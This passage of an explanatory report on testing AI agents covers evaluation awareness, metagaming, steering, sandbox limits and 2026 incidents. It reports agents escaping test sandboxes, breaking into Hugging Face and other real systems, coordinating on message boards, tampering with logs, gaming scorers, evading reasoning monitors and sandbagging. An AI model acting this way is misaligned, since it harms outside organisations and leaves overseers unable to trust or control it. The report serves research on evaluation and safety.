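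A grader model can read the agent's reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. Beam's developers do this for both tests and real traffic, but their *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the absence of such mentions is not evidence that the model is unaware of a test. Models often leave out what influenced them. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet received hints about the answers to questions. When it used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. If models mention tests at the same rate, the count would miss three-quarters of the cases in which recognising a test affected the agent's behaviour.

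To measure how recognising a test affects an agent's behaviour, researchers need to change whether the agent believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. They can add a line about testing to the prompt, edit the agent's reasoning or alter its internal activity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one such experiment, in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly.

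These measurements fit together in a short formula. Let $a_T$ be the share of test runs that the agent takes for tests, and $a_R$ the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. Let $p_1$ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and $p_0$ its failure rate when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then

$$R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{test}} = (a_T - a_R)(p_0 - p_1).$$

The error is zero if tests and real tasks look the same to the agent, or if suspecting a test doesn't change what it does. Otherwise, the error can make the agent look better or worse than it is. It will look worse if it fails more often when it suspects a test.

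The size of the first bracket depends on the kind of test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, evaluation awareness was far more common in traditional tests than in simulated deployments, where it was about as common as in real traffic. Suppose the invoice agent recognises every traditional test and mistakes 5% of real invoices for tests. Suppose also that it never pays without approval when it suspects a test, but pays without approval 2% of the time when it doesn't. It will pass all 3,000 tests, and the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.1%, although the real rate is about 1.9%.

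### Worse in the test than at work

Most worries about evaluation awareness involve an agent that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards. If every agent were like this, tests would at least set a lower bound on the failure rate in real use. OpenAI's comparison of how models treat warnings in tests and in production, which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November 2026, found the opposite behaviour.

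Hsu and Arnesen took their real cases from de-identified Codex records. According to Infobae, all six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they wrote that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The researchers believed that the model's guess about the test's purpose mattered most. When it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed nearly the reverse, that the test was about resisting prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads), it succeeded 22.8% of the time. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

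The invoice agent could make the same mistake. Suppose a note in a supplier's file reads "Disputed, do not pay". The agent would probably hold the payment in normal use, but it might deliberately ignore the note if it thinks someone is testing whether it obeys text planted in files.

The wrong guess probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If every attempt had done as well as those that guessed correctly, the overall score would have risen by about 15 points, which is less than half the largest gap. The attempts that suspected prompt injection may also have involved harder cases, and the real cases may have been easier than the test. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test and real cases only approximately, and that their conclusions are limited by having only six models. Still, testers can no longer assume that an agent does better when it recognises a test, or that it will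 fail at least as often in real use as it did in the test.

OpenAI reports that the test still helped to rank the models. A ranking is most reliable when the test lowers every score by a similar amount, but here the amounts varied a good deal. Suppose one model succeeds 55% of the time in the test and 65% in real use, a gap of 10 points, while another succeeds 40% of the time in the test and 77% in real use, a gap of 37. A large lead in this test is therefore informative, but a model that leads by 15 points could still do worse in real use.

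An agent may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing there is real. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) raises this possibility, and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* gives an apparent example from a simulated business. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it under another name. The testers think the model often excused itself because it knew its actions hurt nobody in the real world. A company that saw only the price-fixing would not know whether the model would do the same in a real market.

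### Better in the test than at work

There is also evidence that some agents cheat less when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" was added to the start of the prompt. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

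peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, the comparison covers one honeypot, and the added line was the most telling one from earlier experiments. The author has also dropped the post's original title, which called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", after a reader's comment.

Across a wider set of test environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had flawed scoring but wasn't built as a honeypot, and peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. A model that had learned to spot honeypots would produce this pattern, though one ordinary task is weak evidence.

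The added line told the model both that it was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. OpenAI's models had to guess something close to this, and sometimes guessed wrong. The two results are compatible because a model that tries to satisfy the grader will behave better than usual when it guesses the grader's aim correctly, and may behave worse when it doesn't.

### Reasoning about the grader

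*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this kind of reasoning metagaming, after players of tabletop games who choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. A model metagames when it reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, beyond anything in the task itself. It can do this without deciding whether it is being tested, and it may be wrong about what the grader wants. If the invoice agent asks for approval only because someone might read the logs, it is metagaming, even in real use. It might stop asking if it is moved to a system that keeps no logs.

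Schoen, of the evaluation company Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, studied OpenAI's o3 model during the reinforcement learning that improved its abilities, before any safety training. On tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), the share of runs in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tests. Metagaming in general also rose on tests of ability. It rose even in settings where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't account for the increase. Thinking about the grader may help a model earn reward. If so, more training of this kind will tend to produce more of it.

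Reasoning about being tested is hard to count because of the words the models use. o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" to refer to whoever was overseeing or grading it, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to work this out.

Safety training had mixed effects. In a task that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even in the log task, the model may have learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about the grader, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which.

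In real use, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. Hsu and Arnesen's figures for real Codex cases, 4.6% to 23.5%, are hundreds of times higher. The two studies probably counted differently, since Schoen and Nitishinskaya included only cases a person had confirmed. Hsu and Arnesen also chose cases that resembled a test of warnings, and such cases are more likely to make a model suspicious.

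### The newest models suspect tests more often

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also checks whether the model suspects a test without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects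 that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

Without that estimate, some of Anthropic's encouraging results are hard to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Part of the improvement could be because Mythos 5.2 is better at recognising such tests. But Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, and only 36% of its audit transcripts reached the awareness threshold, so recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

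OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a similar trend, with more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The new model is also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so counts of stated suspicion may become less reliable as well. Beam is a partial exception because it mentioned testing about as often in safety tests as in real traffic, except in jailbreak tests, where testers try to talk the model out of its safety rules.

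Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, so the true level of awareness may be higher than any of these figures. Anthropic also warns that a dangerous model could look harmless by deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities.

### Making tests harder to recognise

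The obvious remedy is to remove the clues. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that a classifier in Petri 2.0 that screens scenarios for realism reduced test awareness by 47.3%. Such gains may not last. OpenAI points out that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Keeping only the scenarios in which the model never mentions a test can also mislead testers, because in some of them the model will have noticed and said nothing.

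Some tests would give themselves away even if every detail were perfect. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's tasks is a test, and half of all tests leave a master password lying around, while only one real task in a million does. When the agent finds such a password, the odds that it is in a test are

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.999 \times 0.000001} \approx 500 \text{ to } 1.$$

The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Testers care most about serious temptations that are rare in real use. Because these temptations are common in tests, an agent that meets one has evidence that it is being tested.

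Replaying real traffic avoids this problem because each situation appears as often as it does in real use. But this also means it supplies few of the dangerous situations that testers most want to see. Agents are harder to test this way because another model has to simulate their tools. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal that the environment is artificial, even when the task is real.

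### Changing the model's sense of being tested

If testers can't hide the test, they can try to stop the model from registering it. In a common version of this technique, called steering, researchers record the model's internal activity on test prompts and on real ones, and take the difference between the two averages, $v$. As the agent works, they subtract a multiple of that difference from its activity $h$:

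$$h' = h - \alpha v.$$

If the agent then misbehaves more often, its sense of being tested may have been holding it back.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tests this on a model whose behaviour was known in advance, because researchers had trained it to add type hints (notes on the kind of data a program handles) to its Python code in tests but not in real use. Steering the model towards "deployment" reduced the behaviour. Longterm Wiki gives figures from Anthropic's work on an ordinary model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing certain internal features cut stated awareness from 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misalignment rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If those figures are right, the original score of 0% understated the model's misalignment.

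The higher figure isn't necessarily the real failure rate either. One of the features that Anthropic linked to awareness represents fake or suspicious content, and an invoice agent needs something like it to spot a forged invoice. Without it, the agent might pay a fraudster because it can no longer recognise the forgery, and the testers could mistake this for misbehaviour that it had been hiding. They can check whether the altered agent also gets worse at ordinary fraud detection. A company that rents its model usually can't alter the internals.

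Developers could instead train the model to stop thinking about tests, but this is riskier. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against what a model writes, or against what a probe detects, may teach the model to avoid detection. They are checking new detection methods against models' written reasoning while it is still available.

An agent's ability to recognise tests would matter less if it behaved the same way regardless, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, asks for this consistency. The invoice company can look for it without access to the model's internals by running each test invoice twice, once with a line announcing a test and once with a line stating that the payment is live. A difference in how often the agent asks for approval would show that its beliefs about testing affect its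 behaviour, and in which direction. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because an agent that has already concluded it is in a test may not believe the line saying the payment is live.

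## How can an agent be tested without the test doing harm?

The invoice company could test how its agent handles real money by running it on the live payment system. The suppliers and delays would be real and nothing would look staged, but any wrong payment would be real too. A dummy payment tool would avoid that risk, but the company would learn less, because the agent may notice that the tool is fake and the company can't see what the agent would do with powers that the dummy lacks.

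This conflict is greatest in tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Testers want to find the most an agent can do, so they switch off safeguards and give it a hard target, often before anyone knows how it tends to behave. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in such tests had acted against real people or organisations.

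### What each limit leaves untested

Testers usually run the agent in a sandbox to prevent harm, but sandboxes vary a lot in strength. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for scoring each barrier. A barrier scores 1 if it works only when the program inside cooperates, and 3 if the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly. A prompt instruction to stay off the internet would score 1 at most.

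Cutting off an agent's network access protects outsiders, but it also removes them from the test. The agent can't look up a supplier's website, and no stranger can persuade it to do anything. Withholding credentials (passwords and access keys) has a similar drawback. An agent that can access only a dummy account can't empty the real one, but the company doesn't learn how the agent would use full access.

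The company could test the agent on the live system by capping payments at £5 and sending them to an account it owns. But the £10,000 rule would then never apply. The company could lower the threshold to £3 for the test, but the agent might treat a £4 invoice differently from one for £14,000.

Limits on time and steps hide whatever takes longer. If an agent stops waiting for a manager's reply and pays after 60 steps, a test that ends at 50 will miss the payment. Limiting the number of agents hides what they do together. If one run in 1,000 finds a gap in the sandbox, a single run will almost certainly miss it, but there is a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 runs will find it. If the agents can share what they learn, all 1,200 may then use the gap.

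### False assumptions behind the 2026 incidents

OpenAI assumed that its sandboxes would contain the agents it was testing. In July it was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents were not supposed to have open access to the internet or contact with agents in other runs. They gained both, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

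The second false assumption was that each run was an independent test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR, with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the investigation's main figures: about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, and 700 took part in the attack.

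According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI says most of the agents already had the right answer but believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing. This metagaming was based on a wrong guess, and it did far more damage than a wrong guess in a chat.

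OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier. In late May, a team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and OpenAI says the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review didn't cover these warnings. OpenAI's monitors read agents' reasoning in much of its training and coding work, but they did not cover the ExploitGym tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then studied what to look for.

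Anthropic assumed that its tests had no internet connection, and told its agents so. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests used an environment from an outside firm, Irregular, and that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

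The rate of six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, isn't a useful estimate of how often Claude would attack a real company. Four of the six runs came from a single scenario, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A test set with more such coincidences would have produced more breaches by the same model.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had connected the agents to the internet to match what a human attacker could use, and assumed they would use the connection to download tools. In ten runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. No agent broke out of its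 sandbox. AISI had accepted the risk of an open connection with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Of the ten runs, nine were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates come from very unusual conditions, with safeguards off and a difficult hacking task. The nine Mythos 5 runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

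### Tasks that the agent can't finish

In all three organisations' tests, some of the trouble began when an agent couldn't complete its task as intended. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any of the other 700. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude had failed to reach its fictional target before it turned to a real one. At AISI, mistaken instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Blocked tasks can't be the whole explanation, because some agents at AISI also misbehaved when they had everything they needed.

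A sandbox can lead an agent to work around its limits by blocking something the agent's task requires. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but the agent had no internet access and tried to get round the restriction. In July, OpenAI said that another persistent model often kept trying where earlier models would have stopped and reported back. A sandbox may therefore have contained last year's agent only because that agent gave up.

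Testers can reduce the pressure by checking that someone can solve each task within the limits, as AISI now does, and by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop. If the invoice company tests what its agent does when the approval system is down, the agent should be able to hold the payment and tell someone. Otherwise, the company learns little about whether the agent would have taken a permitted option if it had one.

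### When a real system looks like a test

Testers try to make their scenarios look like real use, but if they succeed, a model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic points out that hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a model can't infer from a realistic target that it has left the exercise.

In one of three incidents Anthropic describes, Mythos 5 noted that publishing a piece of booby-trapped software would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, and published the software, which 15 real systems ran. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and kept going. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled incidents, and considers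 them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That assessment is fair for Mythos 5, which acted on a false belief, but harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said clearly which systems were in scope. Adding that to a prompt takes little effort, but it prevents harm only if the agent cooperates.

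### Changes after the incidents

AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests. Live monitoring matters because all three organisations discovered their incidents late. AISI noticed after about three days, and OpenAI noticed eleven days after its agents regained internet access. Anthropic found its earliest incidents, which dated from April, in late July.

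OpenAI paused all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which could resume, as it explained in August. It replaced the live internet in frontier training with an "offline world" of saved web pages. On 20 September a model escaped from this too, and OpenAI stopped frontier training until 1 October. During the pause it set its own agents to attack the new environment. According to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, though other routes may exist. The agents found other weaknesses, which OpenAI used to strengthen its defences.

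On 23 October, OpenAI set out its new policy of no live internet access for frontier training in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It kept to that policy in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, where it also said that it doesn't rely on sandboxing alone. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". OpenAI hasn't said what would justify restoring access.

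The policy protects the public, but it limits what OpenAI can learn from its tests. Saved pages don't change in response to what an agent does, and nobody replies to its messages. Customers will use the released agents on live websites, so OpenAI has to predict how the agents will behave there partly from tests on saved pages. Physically disconnecting the data centres as well would be expensive. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said it would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world and doubted that the extra security would be worth it.

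Official guidance followed on 12 November, when the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance is for organisations that test AI for hacking ability or for use in cyber defence, particularly where agents can run code or use credentials, or where testers have reduced the safeguards. It advises them to:

- work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access;
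- limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke;
- rehearse an emergency shutdown;
- fix weaknesses and apply the lessons of earlier incidents.

The directorate also warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. Anthropic's prompt had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and AISI had thought that models with alignment training might not need to be told to leave outsiders alone. The guidance doesn't cover agents in ordinary use, but the invoice company could follow most of it when testing its own agents.

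### From the sandbox to wider permissions

The chance that a run does harm has two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

A sandbox is meant to make harm very unlikely even if the agent attempts it, so a test without harm may show only that the sandbox worked. To learn how the agent behaves, the company has to count its harmful attempts, including those the sandbox blocked, and keep the log where the agent can't alter it. Greenblatt reports that the agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with logs.

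Suppose the invoice agent never attempts to pay without approval in 3,000 sandboxed runs. The rule of three puts its attempt rate below 0.1%, but only for the permissions it had in those runs. If the company then lets the agent edit suppliers' bank details, it can make mistakes that were impossible before, and the 3,000 runs provide no evidence about them. Its old behaviour could also change. If an agent learns that a tool always refuses its requests, it may stop trying, then start again once the tool works.

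Testing an agent with its safeguards off may also greatly overstate the risk in the finished product. When OpenAI tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, it found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. OpenAI measured this reduction on one set of hacking tasks, so the same reduction can't be assumed for other tests.

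A company can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by widening an agent's permissions in stages. It might start live use with a cap of £100 per payment and require approval above £50. Over the first 300 payments that need approval but don't have it, the company can't lose more than £30,000. If the agent handles all 300 correctly, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1% for payments of that size. The company could then raise the cap to £1,000 for the next 300. At a failure rate of 1%, it should expect to lose at most £3,000, although the worst case is now £300,000. The worst case follows from the cap alone, but the £3,000 estimate also assumes that the agent handles large payments as it handled small ones.

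## Can behaviour be predicted from an agent's goals, values or internal workings?

An agent that handles small payments correctly may handle large ones differently, and knowing its goal might help the company using it predict how. A goal here means an outcome that the agent's choices tend to bring about, whether or not the agent has anything like a human desire. An agent trying to protect the company's money should take more care as the sums grow, while one trying to clear its inbox may look for a way round any approval that delays it. A company that knew this one fact about an agent might be able to predict its behaviour even in situations that nobody has tested or imagined.

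### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for an observer trying to work out what a person wants. They describe the person with a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into a policy π, meaning what the person does in each situation. The observer needs a pair for which

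$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

Suppose the invoice agent always asks for approval before a large payment. At least four explanations fit:

- It values approved payments and plans well.
- It values nothing and follows a fixed habit.
- It values each action it takes for its own sake.
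- It values unapproved payments and always picks the action that serves this goal worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity is not enough to identify the right explanation, or even to rule out the last one, which sounds absurd. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits also generates the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit explanation is close to that minimum. The absurd explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined exactly.

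Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows a person's whole policy and could predict the person perfectly without knowing their goal. A company has seen its agent only in tests, so its forecast depends on how it explains the agent's behaviour there. Suppose the agent asked for approval before making payments. After an upgrade that improved its planning, an agent that valued approved payments would keep asking, while one that valued unapproved payments and had been bad at getting them would stop. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add some assumption that observation can't supply. The obvious one is that a trained agent is fairly good at getting what it aims for, but that still leaves many possible goals.

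### The coin at the end of the level

A competent agent can have a goal that its training record doesn't reveal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, often missing the coin. This failure, known as goal misgeneralisation, occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

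More varied training reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without being told when it had earned a reward.

But someone first has to notice that the coin and the wall always appear together. In the invoice agent's training, perhaps every approved invoice came with an email from a manager. The agent could then have learned to look for the manager's name instead of the approval record. A few emails that mention the manager but have no approval on file could show which one it had learned to look for, whereas thousands more ordinary invoices would not.

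### Measuring what a model prefers

Another approach is to have a model choose between outcomes and fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Each outcome has an average utility *m* and a variance *v*, which allows for inconsistent answers. The gap between outcomes *x* and *y*, measured against their combined spread, is

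$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}.$$

The chance of choosing *x* is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, so it is 50% when the two averages are equal and rises as *x*'s average increases relative to the other.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of them. When these models could answer freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

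That ranking may be partly due to the lack of a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested this by asking a model to rate its preferences between lives in the same countries. The scores were much more even across countries when the model could give a neutral rating, but a ranking reappeared when it couldn't.

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared what models say they value with what they choose. Their system, LitmusValues, covers 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, then gave them 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values. In one, a model could hide another AI's deception to keep promising medical trials running. The rankings from the two tests disagreed, with a correlation of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude.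 Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas.

The size of this disagreement depends heavily on which answers the models are allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 24 models and let them answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions, which they did at least 48% of the time. Ranking values using only the remaining answers raised the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's ranking and its choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to zero or below. Forcing a choice is fairly realistic for the invoice agent, which usually has to do something, but a ranking built from forced choices may make very slight preferences look like a firm order.

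### From preferences to actions

Chiu and colleagues also examined whether values predict risky behaviour. In their dilemmas, actions that served truthfulness were 78% less likely than others to involve power-seeking, and actions that served creativity were nearly three times as likely. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risks, and some labels nearly imply others, since an honest action, for example, can hardly count as deception.

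The better evidence comes from HarmBench, a separate test of whether models help with misuse such as cybercrime. Across 28 models, those that rated privacy higher in the dilemmas tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.51), and those that rated care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Many of these models belong to the same families, so they amount to fewer than 28 independent cases. Correlations of this size could help a company decide which model to examine first, but they are little help in predicting how often an agent will skip an approval.

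A more direct test is whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model ranked highly or one it ranked low. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written after a plain request for more effort won 77% of their comparisons.

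So a utility function can predict one kind of choice very well and have no visible effect on another kind of behaviour. The competition measured only the quality of writing, so preferences may still matter for other behaviour. The invoice agent's decision to pay or wait is more like a choice between outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose and still showed clear preferences. They chose the short version of a task more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. But the models had similar preferences, so knowing them may not help much in choosing between agents.

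Researchers can predict a model's behaviour better when they don't assume that it pursues its preferences perfectly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences measured by direct choices did not consistently explain how models played strategic games. New moves were predicted better when preferences and imperfections in decision-making were estimated together, and a model fitted to one game helped to predict play in others. This approach uses Armstrong and Mindermann's pair of reward function and planner, and makes it workable by assuming in advance what form each can take.

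### Consistent and random errors

Goals help to predict failures only if the failures serve a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, measured how consistent models' errors are. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

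Bias is the part of the error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error.

Suppose two invoice agents each wrongly pay 10% of unapproved invoices. Agent A pays every unapproved invoice marked "overdue" and no others. Agent B has a 10% chance of paying any unapproved invoice. If a wrong payment scores 1 and a correct refusal 0, an invoice that the agent pays with probability *p* contributes *p*² to bias and *p*(1 − *p*) to variance. All of A's error is bias, while 90% of B's is variance. Someone who knew that A was trying to satisfy impatient suppliers could predict its mistakes, but they could not use any goal to predict which invoice B would wrongly pay next.

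In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The tests covered science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk. Longer attempts also had more random errors than shorter attempts at the same task, so task difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but more random ones on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy.

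If this holds for working agents, goal-based prediction will be weakest on long tasks, where companies most need it. But random errors are easier to detect and reduce. The company can measure B's failure rate by testing any sample of invoices, but it will see A's failures only if some of those invoices are marked "overdue". Taking a majority vote of three runs for each payment would cut B's error rate from 10% to 2.8% and leave A's unchanged. Hägele and colleagues found the same effect when they averaged repeated answers, but they note that an agent often can't undo an action and try again. The invoice company would therefore have to hold the vote before it sent the money.

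A high share of random error doesn't mean consistent errors are rare or harmless, because a model can make fewer errors of both kinds while the random share rises. The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent error to dominate. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are closer to that case. They spent days trying to satisfy a scoring program, although their shared message board may have made them more consistent than they would have been alone.

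### Asking the model about itself

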